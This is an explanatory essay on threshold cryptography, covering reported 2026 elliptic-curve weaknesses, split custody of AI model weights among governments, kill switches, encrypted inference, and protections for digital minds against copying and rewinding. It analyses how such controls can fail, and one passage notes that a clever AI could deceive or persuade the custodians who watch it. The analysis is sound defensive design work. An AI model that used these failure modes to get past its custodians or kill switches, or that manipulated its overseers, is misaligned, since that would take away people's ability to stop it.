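The NSA published that list on 2 December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the guidance did not say the listed methods were broken. The next day, Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid but declined to name the algorithms, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

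In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The two companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

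The statement did not name the algorithms either. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) noted that the US government had not identified them and that nobody had said whether the methods were broken or only weaker than expected.

Most of the unofficial evidence points to elliptic curves of about 256 bits. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred this from the NSA's list, which includes P-256 and Ed25519 but omits larger curves and RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger curves and long RSA keys, so the list is weak evidence.

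Hurst's objection is fair, but it does not explain what Google did a day later. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) reports that a source also told the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers may call a method broken when the attack is still impractical. Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the flaw affects a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer.

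### Which parts would fail

If discrete logarithms on a curve became easy to compute, a threshold would not protect a signing key on that curve, because an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key without compromising any holder. This risk is the c in the formula for shared flaws, and no choice of k reduces it. Other parts of a threshold system would fail differently.

| Part | Effect of easy discrete logarithms |
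|---|---|
| Shamir's shares on their own | None, because their secrecy needs no unproved assumption |
| Feldman's commitments | Anyone can calculate the secret |
| Pedersen's commitments | The secret stays hidden, but the owner can hand out inconsistent shares |
| FROST and threshold ECDSA | Anyone can forge signatures |
| Threshold ML-DSA | None, if the rest of the protocol also avoids discrete logarithms |
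| Encrypted channels with elliptic-curve key exchange | Anyone who recorded the traffic can read the shares |

The findings could directly affect NIST's call. The call's basic security level uses P-256 for ECDSA and the curve of the same size for EdDSA, the standard that includes Ed25519. Teams can choose larger curves for the higher level, which NIST recommends but does not require.

Encrypted channels are a weak point even for an owner who uses only Shamir's scheme. Suppose the owner of a 3-of-5 scheme sent the shares over the internet in 2024 and an attacker recorded the traffic. If the attacker can decrypt three of them in 2028, renewing the shares in the meantime will not have helped, because the old shares still reconstruct the same secret. The owner would have to replace the secret itself. Delivering shares by hand avoids this risk but makes it slower to replace a holder. A post-quantum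 key exchange is more practical, although the secrecy of the shares then depends on the exchange's security assumptions.

A compromised signature method is easier to replace if the company acts in time. Devices often contain a public key that they use to check updates, and the company has to use the old signing key to sign the update that installs a new public key. An attacker who can forge the old signature can install a different key before the company installs its new one.

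A company can guard against a flaw in one signature method by requiring two signatures from different families, such as ECDSA and ML-DSA, and rejecting any file that lacks either. Valsorda recommended a key type combining Ed25519 with ML-DSA for the remote-login program OpenSSH. This is multi-source verification with two mathematical problems as the sources, and as usual, the extra source reduces availability. If each signing group can assemble a quorum 99% of the time, and the two groups fail independently, the company can release an update only 98% of the time.

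## Model weights held jointly by several states

Governments that develop an AI model together have reason to worry that the country with the data centres could keep the model for itself. A company's approval rules could not stop that country. Splitting the decryption key among the governments is a possible safeguard, because none of them could then decrypt the stored weights alone.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Other countries could buy votes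 by investing. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

Under the proposal, the project would, "if technically feasible", encrypt the weights, give parts to each founding member, and allow decryption only "if ⅔ of founding members agree to do so". The data centres, half of them in the US, would have "kill switches which leadership from all founding members have access to". Both measures guard against the US taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. Forethought suggests Shamir's scheme or something similar in a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*.

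Forethought does not specify what the "parts" are, who has the whole key at the start, where the model would run after decryption, what happens when a member leaves, or whether one government could use a kill switch alone. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the split weights and the kill switches.

### Fragments, key shares and weight shares

A member's "part" could be a fragment of the encrypted file, a share of the key, or a Shamir share of the weights themselves. Fragments alone don't enforce a threshold, because anyone with the key can read whatever fragments they get. A key share is only about 32 bytes long, and its holder still needs the encrypted file. A Shamir share of the weights needs no key but is as large as the whole model.

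In Krawczyk's 1993 method, the owner not only splits the key but also disperses the encrypted file, so that any k fragments restore it.

Dispersal uses the same kind of polynomial as secret sharing, but every coefficient is data. Suppose an encrypted file consists of the numbers 42, 17 and 5, and any three of five members should be able to restore it. The numbers become the coefficients of 42 + 17x + 5x² modulo 97, the same polynomial that earlier hid the single secret 42. The five fragments are again 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58, but they now store three numbers instead of one.

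The saving weakens secrecy, because a thief who has the fragments 64 and 96 can work out that the second number plus three times the third is 32. The owner therefore has to encrypt the file before splitting it, so that stolen fragments reveal such facts only about the encrypted version.

A two-thirds threshold requires six of nine members, and would require seven if a tenth joined. The table compares three ways for ten members to keep two terabytes of weights under a 7-of-10 rule.

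| What each member keeps | Size per member | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir share of the weights | 2 TB | 20 TB |
| Full encrypted copy and a key share | 2 TB | 20 TB |
| Encrypted fragment and a key share | 0.29 TB | 2.9 TB |

The encrypted file is harder to lose if every member holds a full copy, since any one copy is enough. But if the key leaks, every member can read the model, whereas a member with one fragment would need six more. The project could also choose a lower threshold for the fragments than for the key. With 4-of-10 fragments, storage rises to five terabytes and the encrypted file survives the loss of six fragments, while decryption still requires seven key shares. Krawczyk also proposed signatures or fingerprints for the fragments, so that a member can't corrupt the restored file by submitting a false fragment.

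### Matching key shares to votes

If each founding member held one key share, a 6-of-9 key would not match the project's voting rules. The US can block any major decision because the other countries have at most 48% of the votes. But six of the other eight founding members could decrypt the weights even if the US objected, which the US would probably not accept.

Shamir's idea of giving important holders several shares can fix this, but allocating shares in proportion to votes would not work. The founding members have 67% of the votes, and the US alone has 52%. If decryption requires two-thirds of the founding members' shares, the US can decrypt alone, because it holds 78% of them. If it requires two-thirds of all votes (66.7%), the founding members barely reach the threshold together. Assuming the eight smaller members have equal votes, any one of them could then block decryption unless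 countries outside the founding group also held shares.

A 9-of-12 key fits better, with four shares for the US and one for each other founding member. The US and any five others hold exactly the nine shares needed, while the other eight members together hold only eight.

| Rule | US can act alone | US can block alone | Other founding members needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | Yes | Yes | Even all eight cannot |
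| Major decision | No | Yes | Four, or fewer if the votes fall below two-thirds |
| 6-of-9 key, equal shares | No | No | Four |
| 9-of-12 key, four US shares | No | Yes | Four |

The American veto makes the key easier to lose. Under 6-of-9, the project can lose any three members' shares and still decrypt the model. Under 9-of-12, it loses the model for good if the US loses or destroys its four shares. Forethought expected the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so the loss would be expensive. Storing the four shares at separate sites would protect against a fire, but not against a government that wanted to destroy them.

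Forethought modelled its voting rules on Intelsat, the organisation that built a global satellite communications system in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the US needed some European support. For some decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely.

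A split key's threshold cannot drop automatically after 60 days, so members would have to leave spare shares with a custodian and trust that custodian not to release them early. They would also need new shares whenever voting power changed, as in 1973, when new agreements capped the US at 40% of the vote.

### One government's switch and six governments' key

If any of the nine founding members can use the kill switch, one government can stop a model that six had to agree to start. Suppose each member has a 2% chance per year of using the switch by mistake or because an attacker controls it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 17%. If members can stop the model only by withholding key shares, four must fail or refuse to provide theirs under a 6-of-9 rule. With the same 2% chance per member, the yearly chance of an unintended stop is 0.002%.

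Withholding key shares prevents the next decryption but does not affect a machine that has already decrypted the weights. If the US seized a data centre while the model was running, a working kill switch could stop the model. Whoever controls the building can try to disconnect the switch, but cannot reach key shares held in other countries.

A project could combine the two by making its machines request fresh approval every day and erase the key and the decrypted weights if too few members give it. Four refusals would stop the model within a day, even if nobody could reach the switch. But a network failure that cut off four members would stop it too, and members would have to trust the hardware to erase everything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes similar proposals for training runs, which could start only after every required party signed. It classifies them as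 needing further research and development.

Forethought itself doubted that the US would accept kill switches that others could use. As an alternative, it suggested that each founding member own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only that fraction. A false alarm would then do less damage, but a single member could no longer stop the whole project.

### Renewing shares over many years

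A government may keep its share for decades, which gives spies time to steal shares one by one. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed that holders regularly renew their shares, as in the signing example, and erase the old ones. For a secret that lasts five years, weekly renewal cuts the time an attacker has to collect k shares from five years to one week.

For the 3-of-5 shares of 42, the holders can add r(x) = 10x + 3x², which is zero at x = 0.

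| Holder | Old share | r(x) | New share, modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 13 | 77 |
| 2 | 96 | 32 | 128 = 31 |
| 3 | 41 | 57 | 98 = 1 |

With the same weights as before, the new shares give 3 · 77 − 3 · 31 + 1 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. A thief who stole the first two shares before the renewal and the third after it gets 3 · 64 − 3 · 96 + 1 = −95, which is 2 modulo 97.

No single holder may choose r(x), because anyone who knew it could convert old shares into new ones. Each holder therefore draws its own polynomial and privately sends one value to every other holder, and each holder adds up the values it receives. The holders use Feldman's check, without a constant term, to confirm that each polynomial is zero at x = 0. If a holder sends false values, the others leave its polynomial out.

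The holders can also replace a lost share. After the renewal, holder 4 has the share 84. Suppose holder 2 loses its share, 31. Holders 1, 3 and 4 jointly choose a random polynomial that is zero at x = 2, such as 3x² − 5x − 2, and add its values to their own shares. They send holder 2 the results, which are 73, 11 and 13. Holder 2 calculates the height of the new curve at x = 2,

(73 − 13)/3 + 11 = 31,

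and has its share back. It learns nothing about the secret, because the new curve's height at x = 0 is 40, not 42. Moti Yung, whose lost key stopped the IACR election, was one of the four researchers who devised the method. It could not have helped there, since replacing a share takes k other holders and the election had only two left.

Herzberg and colleagues assumed that enough honest holders remain to reach the threshold, so a 6-of-9 scheme can have at most three misbehaving members. They also relied on a system manager to restart compromised machines and install the correct software. Nine governments that distrust one another have no such manager, so each would have to clean up its own machines and persuade the others that it had done so.

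### When a member leaves

If a member leaves with its share, the others can renew theirs without it. But enough old shares from the same period can still rebuild the key, and no government can prove that it has erased its copies. If two members leave a 6-of-9 project and four of the remaining members secretly kept their old shares from the same period as the departed members' shares, those six governments can rebuild the key.

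A threshold of six among the seven remaining members would let any two block decryption. The seven can lower the threshold to five without rebuilding the key. Six members each split their own share among all seven, using polynomials with a threshold of five. Each member then combines the pieces it receives into a new share, using Shamir's reconstruction weights for the six.

The departing member may also keep its fragment of the encrypted file, which is useless on its own. But renewal does not help if that country hosted a data centre and copied the decrypted weights there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights at a small number of sites, with security that other countries can verify. Fewer governments could then make such a copy, but Forethought wanted data centres in several countries so that no one country would control them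 all.

### Running the model in protected hardware

The project could run the model in secure enclaves like those proposed for AI companies, with the member governments taking the place of the key stores.

This reduces speed only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4–8% loss on Nvidia's H100 chips, which shrank as the chips processed more text at once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the overhead was below 7%.

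The threshold then protects the weights only as well as the hardware does. The country that hosts a machine can open it, probe it and try again for years. The chip's manufacturer matters too. Nvidia is an American company, so the other members would need to know that the US government could not compel it to forge a machine's proof.

### Calculating with split weights

Members could avoid decryption altogether by computing on shares of the weights. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) does this with three servers. Each weight is the sum of three random pieces, and each server holds two of them, so any two servers could reconstruct the weight, but one server's pieces reveal nothing about it.

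Suppose a weight of 6 is split into 1, 2 and 3, and an input of 7 is split into 4, 1 and 2. Multiplying (1 + 2 + 3) by (4 + 1 + 2) gives nine products, and each server calculates three of them.

| Server | Weight pieces | Input pieces | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 1·4 + 2·4 + 1·1 = 13 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 2·1 + 3·1 + 2·2 = 9 |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 4 | 3·2 + 1·2 + 3·4 = 20 |

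The results add up to 42, which is 6 · 7, and become the pieces for the next step. Before passing them on, the servers add random numbers that cancel in the total. Additions require no messages, but multiplications do, and some of a language model's other operations take many rounds of messages.

In 2023, PUMA became the first system of this kind to run a model with seven billion parameters, LLaMA-7B. With an eight-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one), it took 200 seconds to produce one token, and the servers exchanged 1.8 gigabytes. It protects the weights only if at most one server is compromised and that server still follows the protocol.

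Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection had stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. CryptoMoE ran a model with 16.4 billion parameters, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. FLUTE reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the calculation.

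Das and colleagues also projected the time per token for larger models. SIGMA, from 2024, and BumbleBee, from 2025, each use two main parties.

| System | 7–13 billion parameters, measured | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, without preparation | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| PUMA | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

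An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model needs tens of seconds to generate a 1,000-token answer. At SIGMA's projected speed, the same answer would take 32 hours. SIGMA also needs a trusted dealer to prepare about 1.4 terabytes of random data for each run of a model that size. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut SIGMA's running time by about a quarter on BERT-large, a much smaller language model. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), most tests of such systems still go no further than models about the size of BERT-large.

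Some newer systems are much faster but protect something other than the weights. *Maverick* (2026) lets a desktop computer use a 400-billion-parameter model at 24–33 tokens per second, but in that mode it only verifies the server's calculations. Its private mode hides the user's input but not the weights.

A two-thirds threshold makes calculation even harder. When holders multiply two Shamir-shared numbers, the degree of the polynomial doubles, so they need 2k − 1 participants to recover the result, where k is the threshold. A 6-of-9 threshold would require 11 participants, but the project has only nine founding members. They would have to lower the threshold to 5-of-9 or use methods that require more preparation. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested calculations among 11 to 63 parties. Its protocols save work by encoding several values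 in one polynomial, but this reduces the number of compromised parties they can tolerate.

For now, a joint project that wanted to use its model every day would have to decrypt the weights in protected hardware.

### Would more members mean more leaks?

Forethought acknowledged that involving more countries could make information security harder. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, and an AI project that did the same would give spies more places to look. Supporters reply that members could receive encrypted fragments instead of readable weights, and that the project could require strict security from every member and contractor. Countries with a stake in the project would also have less reason to build or steal a rival model. Some supporters see limited spread of the technology as useful because it keeps one country from becoming too powerful.

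Under split custody, a new member state gets a key share and a fragment of the stored weights, but no usable copy. Researchers can still take training methods home, and each new data centre that runs the model is another place where someone could copy it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a simpler arrangement in which licensed companies or agencies in each participating country receive the weights. Each country could then run the model locally without asking the others. But if there are nine full copies and each has a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 17%. A country that left the arrangement would also keep its full copy of the model.

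*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. Members would also have to verify one another's security without learning enough to defeat it. A project could start by protecting stored weights, because dispersal, key splitting and share renewal have existed since the 1990s. Running the model in a country that the other members don't fully trust is a harder problem.

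Forethought's support is tentative. The note's author has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. This doubt is about whether such a project is needed, not whether split custody would work.

### A model that stays encrypted

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on an online forum, would keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs. Developers would train and run the model with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted numbers. Each of n custodians would hold a share of the key, and at least m of them would have to take part whenever someone sent the model a question or read its answer. The shares would be combined only inside a program scrambled so that even the person running it could not find the key.

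The custodians would watch the questions and answers for signs of dangerous behaviour. If they saw any, they would destroy enough shares to make the key unrecoverable. Under a 7-of-10 rule, destroying four would be enough, provided nobody had kept copies. The model could then no longer read its inputs or produce readable answers.

Critics on the forum replied that a physical switch in the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job. They added that the custodians must read decrypted answers, so a clever AI could deceive or persuade them. The proposer agreed that people were the weakest part of the scheme but argued that a thief who stole the encrypted weights could not use them without the key. A physical switch offers no such protection, and the proposer recommended using both.

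That advantage is real, but achieving it currently takes far too much computation. *Cerium* (2025) processed an encrypted 128-token prompt with Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on several graphics processors. The server's copy of the weights was unencrypted, and encrypting it would slow the calculations. The forum proposal would also require a quorum of custodians for every exchange with the model, as well as encrypted training, which is a far larger job than answering a prompt.

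The proposer wanted custodians to remain anonymous so that nobody could threaten them. Governments in a treaty can't be anonymous, but they could keep secret which officials hold their shares.

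## Protecting a digital mind from being copied or rewound

A split key determines who can open an encrypted program, but it doesn't limit how many copies they then run or which saved version they start from. Those limits would matter greatly if the program were a person. In *Secure homes for digital people*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2021) discussed the risks to a "digital person", someone who runs as software. Whoever controlled the hardware could run many copies of that person in horrible conditions, or reset the person to an earlier moment and start again.

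Christiano wanted digital people to control their own surroundings and sensations, and he wanted nobody to be able to duplicate or rewind them without permission.

### A home that nobody else can open

Under the first protection, the person lives in a virtual home and controls every detail of it. They can choose which messages to hear, leave a world run by someone else at any time, and pause themselves for as long as they like, even permanently. Nobody outside can alter their mental state or simulated body.

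To enforce this, the person would combine their own code with the home's and apply indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. If two programs always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026) explains that researchers settled for this definition after a 2001 proof ruled out an ideal version that reveals nothing beyond the outputs. The person would then distribute the scrambled program and try to destroy every unprotected copy.

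Because experience changes a person, the program has to save its state as it runs. Christiano's design uses a scrambled controller that contains a secret key.

1. The operator of the hardware gives the controller the person's encrypted state and a new input, such as a message.
2. The controller checks its own signature on the state and decrypts it.
3. The controller runs the person for one step.
4. The controller encrypts and signs the new state and returns it with the person's output.

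The operator never sees the key or the decrypted state, and the controller rejects any state that someone has altered.

The main obstacle is the slowdown, which Christiano estimated at a factor of around ten billion, enough to turn one second of thought into more than 300 years. He suggested running most of the computation under homomorphic encryption and scrambling only the controller, and guessed that homomorphic encryption might eventually slow computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He would not have been surprised if further shortcuts reduced the slowdown to a factor of two, but he thought 10,000 was also plausible.

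Obfuscation was still "far from practical" when *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposed a more efficient method. *Machina iO*, a PSE project to make obfuscation practical, aims for 64 bits or more in its 2026 roadmap, which is tiny compared with a person. Security is also uncertain. Lattices are the usual route to resisting quantum computers, but according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), every current lattice-based candidate relies on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

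### Why an old state still works

Suppose the controller has produced state 7 and then state 8. The operator can keep a copy of state 7 and submit it again with a different message. The signature is still valid because the controller did sign that state. The controller stores nothing between steps, so it cannot detect that state 7 has already been used.

An operator could therefore show state 7 a billion different messages until one got the desired response. Even a cautious person might make a mistake once, and the operator could build on that success, perhaps until the person revealed their own source code. The person might also have told the operator things that, after the reset, they no longer remember saying.

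Ordinary programs in secure enclaves have the same weakness. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an account with a balance of 300 that pays out 100 and then 200. An attacker restarts the program with the first saved state, and it pays out another 100. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that the enclave can confirm that it wrote the saved state, but not that the state is the latest.

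Christiano's simplest remedy is a small tamper-resistant device outside the home, with its own secret key and a counter. When the operator submits an input, the device signs it together with the counter's current value, then adds one to the counter. The controller accepts an input only if the device signed it for the person's current step. An operator who rewinds the person to state 7 can submit only the input the person already received there, so the operator can make the person repeat that experience but can't try a different message.

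To make a permitted copy, the person needs the public key of a second device, which then keeps count for the copy. A trusted third party could replace the device if the person accepted a round trip to that party for every new input. In Christiano's design, the controller's key protects the state and the device's key fixes the order of inputs. He did not propose splitting either key or asking a quorum of holders, so the person has to trust one device or one outside party.

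He also described a version with much simpler devices, each of which holds two secrets and reveals only one. For every step, the controller hashes the input and the serial numbers of the next 100 devices into a string of 100 bits. Each bit determines which secret the operator must get from one of the current devices. A different input gives a different string, so at least one device would have to reveal both secrets. But all 100 devices have to work, so a single broken one could stop the person permanently. At one input per second, the person would also use up 8.64 million devices a day.

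A third version replaces the devices with a quantum computer holding a secret that nobody can copy, which might remove the need for a trusted party. Christiano gave this idea at least 85% odds of working. It would not protect copies that an attacker made before the person set up the secret, and it would fail against a quantum computer large enough to run the whole home in superposition.

### How many holders have to answer

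If a digital person relies on one device, a thief who extracts the device's key can start a second timeline of that person, and a fault in the device can stop the person permanently. Several outside holders can share the device's job by keeping track of which saved state is newest.

Suppose first that a person runs in a secure enclave. Each time the person's state changes, the enclave waits until q of n holders have recorded the new state number. After a restart, the enclave requests the latest number from q holders and rejects any older state. The enclave signs each number, so a compromised holder can hide the newest one but can't forge a higher one.

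The group that recorded the last update and the group that answers the check have at least 2q − n members in common. If up to f holders are compromised, the overlap must include at least one honest holder, so

2q − n > f.

Suppose also that u holders may be unreachable, counting any compromised ones that stay silent. The enclave can then wait for at most n − u answers, so

q ≤ n − u.

Putting the largest possible q into the first condition gives 2(n − u) − n > f, or

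n ≥ 2u + f + 1.

If one holder may lie (f = 1) and one may be unreachable (u = 1), this means four holders and a quorum of three. Suppose holders A, B and C record state 8 while D is offline. The operator later restarts the person from state 7, and B, C and D answer the check. B lies and D has no record of state 8, but C reports it, so the enclave refuses to start. Three holders would not be enough, because with one unreachable the quorum could be only two, and two groups of two might have only the liar in common.

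A check like this must include a fresh random number, or the operator could replay the holders' old answers. An enclave can supply one, but Christiano's controller can't, because an operator who reruns it from the same state also repeats its random choices. The holders would instead have to sign inputs, as his device does, with each honest holder signing only one input per step. The same quorum works, because two different messages for step 8 would need six signatures, and three honest holders and one compromised holder can supply at most five. The same condition stopped a dishonest server from getting two client lists approved in federated training. Holders could also use a threshold signature, so that the controller would need only one public key.

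However, if two messages reach different holders at the same time, each message may get two signatures, leaving the person stuck. To prevent this, the holders would have to agree on one message before signing. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a research blog, shows that they can't guarantee agreement over a network with unpredictable delays if an attacker can rewind a third or more of them. Tolerating one holder that can be rewound therefore takes at least four holders, the same number as before.

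### From ROTE to current systems

Matetic and colleagues built ROTE because the counters in Intel's processors were slow and wore out. A single update took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and a counter became unusable after about a million updates, or about three days at four updates a second. In ROTE, enclaves on several machines keep counters for one another. The group needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines to tolerate f compromised machines and u unreachable ones. On a fast local network, an update takes one or two milliseconds.

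ROTE writes each new number to a quorum and then reads it back from the same group. Keshavarzi and colleagues judged this safe but found that it can stall, because the same group may not be reachable twice in a row. If all f compromised machines may also stop responding, then u, the number of unresponsive machines ROTE must tolerate, has to be at least f, and ROTE needs 3f + 1 machines to keep working, according to Decentralized Thoughts.

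Holders that restart can cause a subtler failure. Keshavarzi and colleagues give an example with three honest holders and a quorum of two. Adapted to a digital person, the example begins when holder C records state 8, confirms it and crashes. After restarting, C requests the latest number from A and B, and both return 7. B then receives state 8 and confirms it. The update now has two confirmations, but A and C both have 7 on record, so a check that reaches those two would let the operator rewind the person. In the solution Keshavarzi and colleagues propose, each holder counts its restarts so that the others can discard any confirmation it sent before a crash.

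They found a similar flaw in the storage protocol proposed in *RR* (Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, 2023). *RR*'s advice on counting holders is still useful. If one company runs two data centres with two holders in each, one of its administrators could rewind all four, so the designer should plan for all four to fail together. Ronin had the same problem when one company controlled four validators.

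Preventing rewinding does not always prevent copying. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 designs for Intel's enclaves and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by running several copies at once. Three of the 14 already used counters against rewinding. If two copies start together, both may pass the counter check because both have the newest state. For a digital person, the holders therefore have to approve each step, not just each restart.

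Holders also have to be replaceable over long periods, such as when several states keep shares for decades. In *Nimble*, Angel, Basu and colleagues (2023) built a cloud service that can replace the machines that track the latest state, and checked its core protocol with a formal proof. Requests took about 3 to 30 milliseconds, depending on the storage behind the service. Holders in different countries would be more independent than one provider's machines but slower to respond.

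Newer processors still need outside help to protect against rewinding. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, note that Intel's and AMD's recent designs lack the trusted counters that Intel's early enclaves had. *Chimera* (2026) still lists rewinding as an unsolved weakness of protected hardware. Vitalik proposes combining obfuscated programs with a blockchain, because obfuscation alone doesn't stop anyone from copying a program. The computers that maintain the chain would then be the holders, but the controller would need a way to recognise an outdated copy of the chain.

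### When the quorum does not answer

The fail-secure rule is harsh here, because the person stops whenever too few holders respond. But letting the person continue at home without them would undermine the protection, because the operator could produce one timeline in which a message arrived and another in which an outage blocked it, then compare the results.

The table assumes that each holder is unreachable 2% of the time, independently of the others.

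| Holders | Quorum | Compromised holders needed for a second timeline | Silent holders needed for a halt | Hours halted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 175 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 680 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

For short outages, stopping seems clearly right. A paused person feels nothing and wakes up having missed some time, which could be harmful but is usually bearable, whereas an unauthorised copy might suffer for years, and nobody could call it back or even know it existed.

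A permanent halt changes the balance, because the person is then in effect dead. With four holders and a quorum of three, this happens if two holders lose their records or refuse forever, even if the encrypted state is intact. The person should therefore replace a failed holder while the other three can still approve the change.

Any two of the four holders could also stop the person deliberately, perhaps to demand money, and a government with authority over two of them could order them to do so. The operator could stop the person without any holders by switching off the machine. Keeping the latest encrypted state with several operators would help against this, and the quorum would still prevent them from giving the person different messages.

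An older backup is less useful because the person can resume from it only by receiving every signed input since then, and a hostile operator might have kept those inputs from everyone else. Burke and colleagues designed a system for ordinary software that allows authorised rewinding and records it in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Holders could similarly approve a restart from a backup and refuse all further steps on the old timeline. But an operator could falsely report a loss to get another chance to persuade the person, so the holders would need evidence of the loss and a strict limit on restarts.

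### Trust, isolation and imitation

A reader of the essay asked why digital people wouldn't keep physical control of their own hardware. Christiano replied that this was his first choice too, but he expected most digital people to live close together to communicate quickly, and therefore to depend on other people's machines. He thought trust would usually protect them better than elaborate cryptography. Even a mature version of his scheme would probably be too slow for most digital minds, and he described it as an enjoyable cryptography problem rather than a serious plan.

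The same reader objected that retreating to a private home amounts to solitary confinement. Christiano answered that two people could each stay in their own home and still feel as if they were in the same room. The reader pointed out that a captor would control the connection between them. Christiano accepted this and said that a captive could pause or find something else to do at home.

That reply leaves a captive to choose between isolation and not existing for a while, and the captor can still delete them. The scheme's defenders argued that an operator who can't exploit people has little reason to run them. This argument is persuasive if the operator wants free labour, but less so if they want to silence somebody.

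One reader described a threat that no quorum can stop. An attacker could train a model on a person's messages until it predicted their reactions well, then test a billion approaches on the model and use the best one on the real person. The person could limit this by saying less to strangers, but this would leave them more isolated.
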